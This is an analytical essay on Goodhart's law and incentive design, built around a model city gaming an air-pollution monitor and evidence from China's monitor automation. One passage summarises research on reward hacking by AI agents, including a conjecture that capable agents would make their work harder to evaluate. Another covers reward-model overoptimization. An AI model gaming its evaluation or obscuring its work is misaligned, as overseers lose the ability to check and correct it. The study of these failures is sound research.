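In the last two rows, upstream action rises from 0.2 to 0.67. This displacement occurs without shared costs or a target, and it comes entirely from the ministry's response to the seal. But the surplus also more than triples, so finding more water trucks after a sealing programme does not show that the programme was a mistake. The report, R, is 1 in both rows, so a ministry that watched only R would see no change.

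With harmful upstream action, the best bonus becomes (α − hβ)/(α + β + γ), which shrinks as h grows and reaches zero at h = 0.5. Above that, the formula gives a negative bonus. This would reward bad reports, which a city can always produce by idling a diesel lorry next to the monitor, so the ministry does best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find in their own model that it may be best not to reward a desirable activity, even when a perfectly reliable measure of it exists, if the agent can always lower its measured performance for free.

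In this model, a ministry that always picks the best bonus never loses by sealing, whatever h is. I would not rely on that result much, partly because the model is very simple. Ewert and Wagenhofer's *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* studies a company whose manager can do productive work or manipulate earnings, and whose auditor also acts strategically. The owners choose the manager's pay optimally and enforcement costs nothing. Even so, stronger enforcement can lower both the value of the firm and the quality of its reports, typically when enforcement becomes too strong.

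The other reason is that the ministry has to know β. Suppose it believes that a sealed monitor measures what residents breathe. It then has good reason to pay the full bonus of 1, and the city responds with 1 unit of honest effort and 2 of upstream action. The work costs 1.5 and produces a benefit of 1, so the surplus is −0.5. The city gains, but the ministry pays 3 for an improvement worth 1. When the ministry distrusted its figures and paid 0.1 for them, the surplus was 0.05. Sealing the channel has lowered the total surplus, even though the seal works perfectly, because the ministry took it for a guarantee about G.

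### Accurate measures that still distort

The ministry obtains 0.1 of the ideal surplus before sealing and 0.33 after it. The economist George Baker worked out the geometric meaning of this share. He argued in 1992 that an imperfect performance measure leads agents to put their effort in the wrong places, and in papers from 2000 and 2002 he proposed using an angle to measure how misdirected that effort is.

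Gibbons gives a plain version with two actions. What the agent contributes is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and what the principal can measure is p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, plus some noise in each. The pair (f₁, f₂) is an arrow pointing in the direction the principal values, and (g₁, g₂) is an arrow pointing in the direction that pays. Let θ be the angle between them. If both actions are equally costly and the agent does not mind risk, the best bonus is

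b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. At θ = 0 the agent's interest and the principal's coincide. At 90 degrees every action that raises the measure is worthless, and the best bonus is zero. In one of Gibbons's examples the principal values only the first action but the measure counts both equally, so the arrows are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The angle is 45 degrees and the best bonus is one half. That is the city with a sealed channel, if spraying and honest effort are equally easy.

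Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, turns this into a statement about surplus. When the agent's actions have separate and equal costs,

surplus = (best possible surplus) × cos²θ × (a factor for risk)

The risk factor is below 1 if the measure is noisy and the agent is risk-averse. Removing the noise raises it to 1, but the cos²θ factor remains, so greater accuracy cannot compensate for rewarding the wrong thing. A sealed, perfectly calibrated monitor has a risk factor of 1, but its angle θ still depends on where it is placed.

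Budde also extends the formula to unequal costs. For the model city, the generalized cos²θ is exactly α/(α + β + γ). In cost-adjusted units, the angle is about 72 degrees while the channel is open and about 55 degrees once it is sealed. Reducing the angle to zero would also require removing upstream action.

The problem can also be smaller when the agent's actions make each other easier. In an example of Budde's, the principal again values only the first of two actions and the measure counts both, but doing either action makes the other easier. The uncorrected formula gives half the best possible surplus, while the correct figure is three quarters. Something similar could happen if a city bought street sweepers for the monitor's street and could then cheaply send them round the neighbouring streets on the same shift.

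A ministry should choose its monitors by the actions they will induce, rather than by how closely their figures have tracked the city's air in the past. A monitor beside a park may track the city's air closely for ten years and still be the easiest one in the country to spray. Gibbons, following Baker, calls judging a measure by its past correlation a persistent confusion. A measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, and in Gibbons's words, "alignment is more important than noise." A division's earnings and its company's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager who receives a bonus for earnings will neglect long-term work that the share price reflects.

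The same reasoning explains why a school system might give standardized tests every year but never tie teachers' pay to the results. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, credit Baker with this illustration of how informative measures degrade. The scores are useful as long as nobody's pay depends on them, but once they determine a bonus, teachers have a reason to teach to the test.

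Holmstrom and Milgrom's model starts from that dispute over teachers' pay. A teacher divides attention between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. If the test is free of noise, their formula for the best bonus on basic skills reduces to

b = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on basic skills raises the marginal cost of effort on thinking, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on thinking raises that same marginal cost. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the two kinds of teaching do not interfere, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best bonus drops to 0.4, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. The lost thinking skills correspond to h.

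They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 tried to improve her performance rating by giving pupils in her geography classes answers to questions on a statewide test. Better security for the exam papers would have stopped her, but it would not stop a colleague who drills pupils on the tested material all spring and neglects their essay writing.

### Is changing the world too expensive?

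One objection to premise 3 is that physical action takes far more effort than forgery. Someone can falsify a figure with a few keystrokes, but cleaning the air at an inlet takes a truck, a driver and a tank of water every day. Dua and colleagues similarly argued that forcing cheats to act physically instead of through software would deter most of them.

Once the channel is sealed, the city can no longer forge readings, so it compares the truck with honest work, not with forgery as the objection does. Closing a coal plant can cost many times more than a truck. Agents in general face the same kind of choice. *Testing for Distortions in Performance* (2015) describes agents who can raise measured outcomes either through the productive work the principal intended or through unintended actions that are easier or cheaper.

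Premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs. If each action gets harder the more the agent does of it, upstream action does not have to be easier than honest effort overall, and making it harder shrinks the gap without closing it. Suppose spraying is twice as hard as honest effort, so that β is 0.5. At a bonus of 1, the city still adds half a unit of spraying to its one unit of honest effort, because the first litres of water cost less than the last new bus.

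The objection succeeds if even the first step upstream is expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss cost curves of this type, where an agent does none of an activity until the reward passes a certain level. Suppose each unit of spraying costs a city an extra 1.5, for hiring the crew and for the risk that a neighbour films it, so no city will spray for a bonus of 1. When the ministry seals the channel and pays that bonus, it gets one unit of honest effort, no upstream action and the full surplus of 0.5. Premise 3 is then false, and sealing the channel solves the problem completely.

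If the city faces the target of 10 instead of the bonus, the same extra charge has a different effect. While the channel is open, the city meets the target with 1.25 units of honest effort and 8.75 of tampering. The next unit would cost 1.25 by either route, so the city does no spraying at 1.5. Once the channel is sealed, meeting the target without spraying would take 10 units of honest effort, and the last of them would cost 10. Spraying at 1.5 becomes worthwhile, and the city ends up with 4.33 units of honest effort and 5.67 of this upstream action.

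So a lack of past upstream manipulation is weak evidence that it takes too much effort, since forgery may just have been easier. How much effort people will make also depends on the stakes. Nobody would have used the water truck to meet a target of 1, even after the channel was sealed.

The cases Gibbons collects offer some evidence about real costs, though they are anecdotes about firms and none compares a channel before and after sealing. At H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments to customers and by paying for services in advance, at some cost to the company. Moving a delivery by a week is a physical action, but it takes little effort, and an accurate ledger would record the new date. Sears paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized,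 and the mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they did not need. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, after California officials had prepared to close its repair business across the state. The profits had been real, and h was evidently large in this case.

Gibbons also cites a counterexample. When a firm that installs car windshields switched from salaries to payment per piece, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted workers who would do well under it. Installers had few ways to raise the count without doing the job, because it is easy to tell whether a windshield is in the car. Gibbons doubts that many jobs are as narrow and as easy to monitor. The field evidence on whether agents move upstream after a channel is sealed comes from air monitors, company accounts and nuclear tests.

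### Agents that want something besides the reward

Premise 1 describes an agent that cares only about R and its own costs, but real agents usually care about other things too. Most city engineers want clean air, and most teachers want their pupils to learn.

One reply is that the premise does not require a relentless maximizer. The city with the target wanted only a figure good enough to qualify for its grant, yet it showed more displacement than the city that kept earning with every unit.

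A better objection is that people do useful work without any reward for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker enjoys working up to some limit and, within that limit, is indifferent between tasks and willing to follow the employer's wishes. One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without these. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention to the schedule, so the best contract is a fixed fee. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on the contract the principal chooses, since an agent on a fixed fee has no financial reason to prefer a good report to a bad one.

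But removing the bonus may not remove the motive. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers can have reasons to teach to the test even if no money depends on it directly. High scores may persuade the school that a teacher is talented, which may lead to a raise later or a better class next year. Similarly, a ministry that publishes a league table of cities attaches a reward to R even if it pays no grant.

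Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents that may be partly motivated by the goal. A number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ is the degree to which the agent has taken on the principal's objective. They assume only that the agent behaves as if it were making calculations, and one can estimate λ by comparing its behaviour with and without the evaluation.

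In their model the agent has a limited budget of effort to divide among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A covered aspect gets weight from the reward and from the agent's own concern. An uncovered one gets weight only from that concern, which is 1 − λ times what the principal would give it. Uncovered aspects are therefore always the most undervalued, and Wang and Huang prove that for any λ above zero the agent divides its effort differently from how the principal would, and the principal is worse off. Throughout the proof the agent takes the evaluation system as given and cannot alter it. So the theorem is already about a sealed channel, although they do not present it that way. (They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that agents above some level of capability would spend effort on making their work harder to evaluate, without touching the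 evaluator's code.)

The model city allows a similar calculation, with a somewhat more hopeful result. Let the channel be sealed and the bonus be 1, and let the city put weight λ on its bonus and 1 − λ on its residents' air. It then does one unit of honest effort whatever λ is, since both motives favour it. Its upstream action is

u = β(λ − (1 − λ)h)

or zero if that is negative. When upstream action is harmless, a city that is 20 per cent motivated by the bonus still does 0.4 units of it, against 2 for a city that cares about nothing else. This agrees with Wang and Huang, in that a little interest in the reward produces a little distortion. When upstream action is harmful, concern for the goal can stop it altogether. At h = 1 a city that gives the two motives equal weight does no upstream action at all, and in general u reaches zero once λ falls to h/(1 + h).

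Mixed motives therefore protect best against the most harmful actions. A decent official will not divert lorries past a primary school to lower a monitor's reading, but may well approve a little extra street-washing near the monitoring station, which hurts nobody and could pass for good housekeeping. The extra washing still opens a gap between R and G.

If agents differ in what they care about, the principal can also choose among them. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences favour what the firm measures badly. The firm can then offer strong rewards for what it measures well and rely on the manager's own preferences to keep the rest from being neglected. This could explain why companies with strong environmental and social commitments often tie little of their chief executive's pay to such goals, but hire executives who believe in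 them. The ministry's equivalent would be a city where a clean-air campaigner runs the environment office. This answers premise 1, but it depends on finding out what a candidate cares about, and a candidate who wants the job has reasons to exaggerate.

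## Which Goodhart failures sealing removes and which it leaves

The model city deliberately opened a gap between its report and the goal because it benefited from doing so. A proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law that cover both situations, and most of the variants have subtypes with their own formulas. In each case, sealing removes the failure only if the failure depends on something altering the path from the measured quantity (Q) to the report (R).

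### Ordinary noise

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

R = G + noise

Suppose the ministry gives every city a clean-air score, with 0 for the average city and higher numbers for cleaner air. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained on an imperfect score, gives a formula for how much of a high score to put down to luck. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero, then

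expected G = R × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Here Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a quantity is. If both variances are 1, a city that scores 4 has an expected G of 2. The formula doesn't depend on whether the score is signed, so the expected G is 2 either way.

Sealing helps if some of the noise enters after the measurement. Suppose clerks copy the figures by hand and add errors with a variance of 1, on top of a variance of 1 from the site and the instrument. A score of 4 then implies a G of only 1.33. If the instrument sends signed readings straight to the ministry, the same score implies a G of 2. For it to imply a G of 4, the ministry would also have to remove the noise from the site and the instrument. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this shortfall the most fundamental Goodhart effect, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

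This effect is also mild, because a city that scores 4 still has better expected air than one that scores 3. A ministry that picks the top scorer therefore chooses correctly and only has to expect worse air than the score suggests. If this were the only effect, the goal would always rise with the proxy. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising, so either the noise must have been of a different kind or another Goodhart variant must have been involved.

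### Rare, large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare much more slowly, as with personal fortunes, a few of which are thousands of times larger than the typical one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the regressional case, concludes that the right amount of optimization depends heavily on this difference, and that one can optimize fully when errors are light-tailed but should hold back when they are heavy-tailed.

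In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. They then work out several cases of what happens when someone uses the proxy to select an ever smaller top fraction of the options.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
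| Bounded | Power law (heavy-tailed) | The goal rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The proxy remains excellent |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The proxy and the goal become negatively correlated |

Even with normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. This can happen while the goal rises, because the members of a very select group hardly differ in score.

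A small calculation shows how a higher proxy score can indicate a worse outcome. Suppose a city's score is the cleanliness of its air, G, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error that follows a power law whose density falls with the fifth power of its size. To score at least 4, a city with the cleanest air (G = 1) needs an error of at least 3, and a city with the dirtiest (G = 0) needs an error of at least 4. Under this power law, errors above any threshold average four thirds of that threshold, which is 4 for the clean city and 5.33 for the dirty one. Adding G gives average scores of 5 and 5.33, so among cities that score at least 4, a higher score is evidence of dirtier air.

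A high overall correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection when the proxy's errors are thick-tailed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 can do harm when used to select fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their formula gives a limit of roughly the top one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

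El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure they used to compare versions underestimated how hooked users become on what they have already seen, but it correlated with the goal at 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They call this suggestive but not compelling evidence about the real world. It does show that such a failure can happen without tampering, since the computer calculated the measure exactly as specified.

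The outcome can be worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting harder for high scores lowers the goal's expected value without limit. The worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the highest scores come from them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, extreme selection ends up no better than choosing at random. An enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error, so it provides almost no information about the goal. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

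Finding out which of these cases occurs in practice requires measurement. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. One model's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by a language model, but its results on random strings of text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of the goal.

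*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know the regime in advance, because it depends on the tails of a goal that nobody can write down, and it treats the harmful regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is convincing for such systems, but ignorance about a tail is not evidence that the tail is heavy. A ministry can do better by sending staff with portable instruments to a sample of cities to see how wrong the reports are. Even so, a sample of fifty cities would reveal little about an error that occurs once in a thousand.

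Sealing can help more here than its effect on the variance suggests, because copying errors are often rare and large. If a clerk types 4.5 micrograms for 45.0, that city wins the prize for the cleanest air in the country. Signed transmission prevents this error. Sealing doesn't remove rare, large errors that come from the sites, so the prize might still go to a city whose inlet happens to be next to a hospital vent that blows out filtered air.

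Protecting data also adds no information about the goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much this limits a system that picks among possible answers to a question. The true values of the answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the system knows only the results of N comparisons between pairs of answers. Let p be the share of all answers that suit a given question, and let K measure how far the system departs from its original behaviour. The average gain over choosing blindly is at most

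σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pN))

If σ and p are 1 and K is unlimited, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow at most 5.4. A thousandfold increase in data therefore raises the ceiling by less than 40 per cent. The team's experiments with language models closely fitted the predicted pattern. Noise in the comparisons does not change the ceiling, so a seal that kept every comparison free of error would not raise it.

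*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the proxy as a limited amount of information about the true goal, measured in bits. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, there is a proxy that a sufficiently limited agent can use to improve on the present state. Sealing the channel keeps the bits intact but doesn't change their number or the agent's capabilities.

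### Readings outside the usual range

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy leaves its usual range, into two subtypes. One is model insufficiency, where the principal relies on a simplified relationship that holds only approximately:

R = G + (what the simplified relationship leaves out)

The omitted part is small in the usual range and grows outside it. Suppose the ministry has studied cities with about 85 micrograms of particles at the inlet and found that residents breathe air about 5 worse, so that G = Q + 5. The true relationship is

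G = Q + 5 + (85 − Q)²/200

At Q = 75 the extra term is 0.5, too small to notice. Suppose a city then bans cars from its centre and Q drops to 25. The ministry infers that residents breathe air with 30 micrograms, but the true figure is 48 because people in the outlying districts still heat their homes with coal. The ministry's rule for interpreting the reading is wrong, even though the reading is accurate and the city did not game anything.

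The other subtype is a change in regime, where a different relationship applies beyond some value a:

G = R + x if R is at most a
G = R + y if R is above a

Sometimes the world changes at that point. The relationship between height and wind speed, for instance, is different above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In other cases the instrument reaches its limits. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. An air monitor that cannot register more than 500 micrograms will report 500 when smoke from a forest fire raises the level to 900, even though its signature is valid, it runs the approved program and nobody has touched it. Sealing the monitor will not fix this, so the ministry needs one with a wider range.

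*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall of the true score in its experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. It illustrates this with a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were better. The model keeps rewarding length even after extra length stops improving the answers. Sealing the reward model would preserve this mistake, which it learned in training.

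### Interfering with causes

Causal Goodhart comes from the principal's own interventions. For example, an official who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills has to allow for the windmills' effect on the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases of causal Goodhart.

In a shared cause intervention, the principal acts on something that influences both the goal and the metric. Suppose lorry traffic explains most of the differences between cities, both in the air that residents breathe and in the air at the inlets. Let traffic have a variance of 8, and let all other influences on G and on R be independent, with a variance of 1 each. Across cities, G and R then have a correlation of 8/9, or about 0.89. If the ministry bans lorries everywhere, the air improves everywhere, but the remaining differences in G and R are independent. The correlation drops to zero, and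 the ministry can no longer use the figures to tell which cities have the cleanest air. A seal would not prevent this, because the figures are genuine both before and after the ban.

An intermediary intervention acts somewhere between the goal and the metric. For example, a city might install an air purifier that holds the air at the inlet at 55 whatever happens elsewhere, so that Q = 55 replaces Q = G + d. Sealing does not prevent this, because it protects only the later steps, which still turn 55 at the inlet into a report of 56, given the instrument's usual error of 1. Rigging the instrument is also an intermediary intervention, but sealing does stop it. An account of what sealing achieves therefore has to separate interventions that change the air at the inlet, which sealing leaves, from those that interfere with the later steps, which it stops.

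Metric manipulation needs dividing too. Sealing prevents the basic case, such as a teacher changing grades. But Manheim and Garrabrant also apply the term to an agent who finds an additional cause of the metric, Y, that the principal overlooked or that had never varied before:

R = G + Y + noise

The water truck is such a cause. In Manheim and Garrabrant's diagram, one arrow runs from the goal to the metric and another from Y to the metric. Without a separate node for the measured quantity, Q, a truck driver and a forger look the same in the diagram, because each adds an arrow to the metric. Once Q is included, the forger's arrow points to R and the truck driver's points to Q, so sealing removes only the forger's.

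A principal can also misunderstand the causes without intervening. For example, the ministry may not know that a wood-fired bakery has opened beside one of the stations. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, overlooked causes and intermediaries do not produce causal Goodhart if the principal only selects. The bakery's smoke makes the regressional effect worse if it behaves like the noise the ministry already allows for, and otherwise it creates an extremal effect. Sealing does not remove the smoke from the readings in either case.

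### Agents who know the metric

Sealing stops agents who forge numbers, which is one form of adversarial Goodhart. The other three patterns Manheim and Garrabrant describe don't require forgery.

They call one of them Campbell's law, after the social scientist Donald Campbell. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant model, the agent knows the principal's metric and influences which options the principal gets to choose from. Suppose a contractor proposes clean-air projects, and the ministry funds the ones that promise the largest improvement at the monitor. That improvement is

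(improvement in the city's air) + X

where X is any extra effect at the inlet alone. The contractor wants profit and proposes the projects that score highest on

(profit) × X

Among the projects with a positive X, the contractor's choice of what to propose favours those that combine a large effect at the inlet with a large profit. When the ministry picks the proposals that most improve the monitor's reading, it tends to pick a large X, and a large profit comes with it. X and profit may have been unrelated across all conceivable projects. The contractor linked them through this choice, without falsifying any figures.

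The other two patterns are cobra effects, in which the principal's own incentive changes what the agent wants:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + metric

In a normal cobra effect, the agent responds by changing the causes of the metric, as the snake breeders did in the colonial story. An official who guarded the count of dead cobras perfectly would have stopped people from claiming twice for the same snake, but would still have paid for every cobra they bred and killed, because each was a real dead cobra. Other examples are a city that hires a water truck to win its grant and a restaurant that cleans only the rooms it expects the inspector to visit.

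In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among existing options. Suppose a city can choose where to put its air monitor, so it tests 20 sites and picks the cleanest. If pollution varies randomly across the sites with a normal distribution, the cleanest will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. The city has not changed the air or touched the instrument, so a seal would have nothing to detect.

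Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, separates Campbell's concern from Goodhart's. Campbell worried about participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart noticed that inferences about a system break down when the rules change, which can happen without any exploitation. Manheim discusses seven properties of a metric, including non-corruptibility, which covers both who can change the data and whether participants can use the system to cheat. Sealing the channel settles who can change the data but leaves the question of cheating largely open. Manheim also notes that the goal itself may be incoherent, as when the members of a committee want different things, and that a better proxy cannot solve this problem. A sealed channel would then accurately measure something the committee had never agreed to pursue.

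### Sorting the failures by where they happen

Sealing has no single effect on adversarial Goodhart, because an agent can use any route that the other variants describe. The word "adversarial" describes who caused a failure and with what aims, but the effect of a seal depends on where the interference happens. Critics of the taxonomy who find the category too broad to be useful are therefore right when it comes to judging a seal. The table below lists adversarial failures by route, and the results would be the same without the label.

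Another criticism, fair only when the noise is normal, is that regressional Goodhart is not what Goodhart meant. He described a regularity that collapses under pressure, and with normal noise nothing collapses. A score of 4 implies an expected G of 2 both before and after the ministry starts to select by it, and the top scorer remains the best choice. With heavy-tailed noise, however, hard selection alone can make a measure useless or misleading among the top scorers. Leaving out regressional Goodhart would delete the only row in which sealing reduces a failure without removing it, and would change no other row.

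"Untouched" in the table means that sealing does not prevent the failure. When an agent causes the failure, sealing can even lead to more of it, as the cost model showed.

| Variant | Example at the monitor | Effect of sealing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The prize goes to a city with a lucky site and a lucky year | Reduced | Copying errors disappear, but errors from the site and the instrument remain |
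| Extremal: model insufficiency | The centre gets much cleaner and the outlying districts do not | Untouched | The reading is right and the ministry's rule for interpreting it is wrong |
| Extremal: change in regime | The instrument cannot register more than 500 | Untouched | The instrument works as designed |
| Causal: shared cause | A lorry ban cleans every city, and the figures no longer rank them | Untouched | The figures are genuine throughout |
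| Causal: intermediary outside the channel | A purifier holds the air at the inlet at 55 | Untouched | The intact channel passes the 55 on |
| Causal: intermediary inside the channel | A technician rigs the instrument | Removed | The instrument is part of the channel |
| Metric manipulation: forged number | An official types in 56 | Removed | The report must match the reading |
| Metric manipulation: added cause | A truck sprays water near the inlet | Untouched | The truck changes Q |
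| Adversarial: Campbell's law | A contractor proposes only projects that link its profit to the monitor | Untouched | The contractor shapes the choices and leaves the data alone |
| Adversarial: normal cobra effect | A city hires the water truck to win the grant | Untouched | The incentive adds a motive, but the route is still upstream |
| Adversarial: non-causal cobra effect | A city puts its monitor at the cleanest of 20 sites | Untouched | The city selects among genuine readings |

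## Changing the measured world: air monitors, company accounts and nuclear tests

Cities can still use water trucks after a channel is sealed, but that doesn't mean they will. The best evidence on whether agents change what is measured once they can no longer forge the reports comes from China. Between 2012 and 2016, the central government took over the reporting of air pollution from local officials, and then took over the monitors as well. City leaders had reason to care about the readings because their promotion depended partly on environmental targets. Satellites observed the haze over the same cities throughout, so economists can compare the reports with a measure that local officials could not alter.

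### Automatic reporting

Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central authority, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From 2012 to 2014 the government automated the network in three waves of cities. Stations then sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the public could follow them hour by hour. The system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. Leaving out bad days also became harder, because a valid yearly average required 324 days of data instead of 60.

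Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the date each city automated its air pollution reports to detect earlier falsification. Actual pollution should not jump on that date, so a sudden jump in the figures points to a change in the reporting. They applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels rose immediately by 35 per cent, and the increase lasted.

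That percentage is relative to the average after automation, which was 99.5 micrograms per cubic metre. A typical city with 100 micrograms in its air had therefore been reporting about 65. Greenstone and colleagues (2019) give two reasons to think the jump occurred because the old reports were too low. The government bought new instruments for other pollutants but kept the existing equipment and method for PM10, so the jump did not come from a better sensor. Satellite measurements of how much sunlight airborne particles block also showed no matching jump. In the notation of the model city, automation removed a large gap between the reading M and the report R, while the air at the inlet (Q) did not change.

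The team also estimated the jump for 74 individual cities. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the estimates were positive in more than 70 per cent of them, so a few cities do not explain the average increase. The increase was statistically significant in 33 cities and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of those. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air tended to have underreported more.

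Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and concluded that the original findings stand. The results held up under different ways of handling the weather data. One sub-sample showed a discontinuity in the satellite measure, but it was too small to matter, and the full sample showed none.

Sealing this channel also had a benefit that the cost model leaves out, because accurate readings can help people protect themselves even when nobody cleans the air. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves less than they would have with accurate figures. Cities ran information campaigns about air pollution at the same time, so the better data may not explain the whole increase.

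Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that manipulation had usually meant selective reporting and false numbers. Spraying water in front of a monitor got more press coverage but was probably less common. Under the cost model, spraying could become more common once the cities lost access to the figures.

### Cleaning the air near the monitors

China's central government judged a city by the average of its monitors, so an official could improve the figure by cleaning only the air that reached them. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether officials did this. They used satellite estimates of fine particles across China from 2008 to 2017 to compare areas within 3 kilometres of a monitor with areas that had none nearby. Pollution had followed similar trends in both before monitoring was automated. Afterwards,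 it fell by 3.2 per cent near the monitors relative to the unmonitored areas.

*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a later summary of the study, describes how cities did this. In 121 government documents, 72 cities openly mentioned special measures near monitors, such as restricting coal and traffic or suppressing dust. Heat-detecting satellites showed a 10.1 per cent drop in the probability of industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a monitor, relative to unmonitored areas. Relative humidity near the monitors rose, as expected if cities were spraying water there. The estimated reduction in pollution across whole cities was small and statistically insignificant.

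Most of this is upstream action, but milder than the model city's spraying. If a council closes a boiler house near a monitor, people nearby breathe cleaner air, and monitors are usually in built-up areas with many residents. The closure serves the goal a little but improves the report much more. In the model, it is a mixture of honest effort and upstream action, and the harm h per unit is small unless the boiler house moves to another district. Yang and colleagues point out that the benefits went mainly to richer, urban residents, and that the monitors became less representative of their cities.

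The study also comes close to testing displacement. After automation, the differences between monitored and unmonitored areas were larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system. Displacement would produce this pattern, because those cities lost the most when they could no longer alter the figures. The response was also stronger in cities with pollution-reduction targets, as expected under the cost model, and in cities whose leaders had good prospects of promotion.

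The pattern could have other explanations, however. Cities that once falsified their data may have had more ambitious or less scrupulous leaders, who would have exploited any measure. The government also began its "war on pollution" and set new air-quality targets while it was automating the monitors, so some cities might have concentrated on the area around their monitors even under the old reporting system. The pattern supports displacement, but it cannot show how much of the clean-up came from automating the monitors and how much came from the targets.

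The 3.2 per cent and 35 per cent figures do not show that the cities recovered only a tenth of what they had lost. They describe different pollutants, and the smaller figure is an average over a circle 6 kilometres wide. A truck that wets one street beside an inlet might lower the reading a good deal and barely change that average. Still, a city would need a very effective form of upstream action to hide a third of its pollution, as it could when it typed in the numbers.

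### Handing the monitors to outside firms

Automation protected the data during transmission, but the cities still looked after the stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers to lower the readings, and sometimes removed it when the figures looked too low. This is channel tampering, because the cotton filters the air after it has reached the inlet. The environment ministry also reported that spraying water near the sensors was a common tactic.

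In late 2015 the ministry hired six private firms to operate nearly 1,500 stations, and by the following autumn they were running almost all of them. Under the contracts, the ministry paid the firms itself, so no firm depended on a city for its monitoring fee. It also divided the cities into twelve lots, two per firm, and normally spread each lot over several provinces to make it hard for a firm to grow close to local officials.

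The cities could still hire the firms for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus gave to the six firms between 2015 and 2018, mostly for additional monitoring stations in industrial zones and less urban areas. They compared each city's contracts with the firm that ran its national monitors to its contracts with the other five firms. After the reform, the probability that a city gave its monitoring firm a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase was sudden and came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion.

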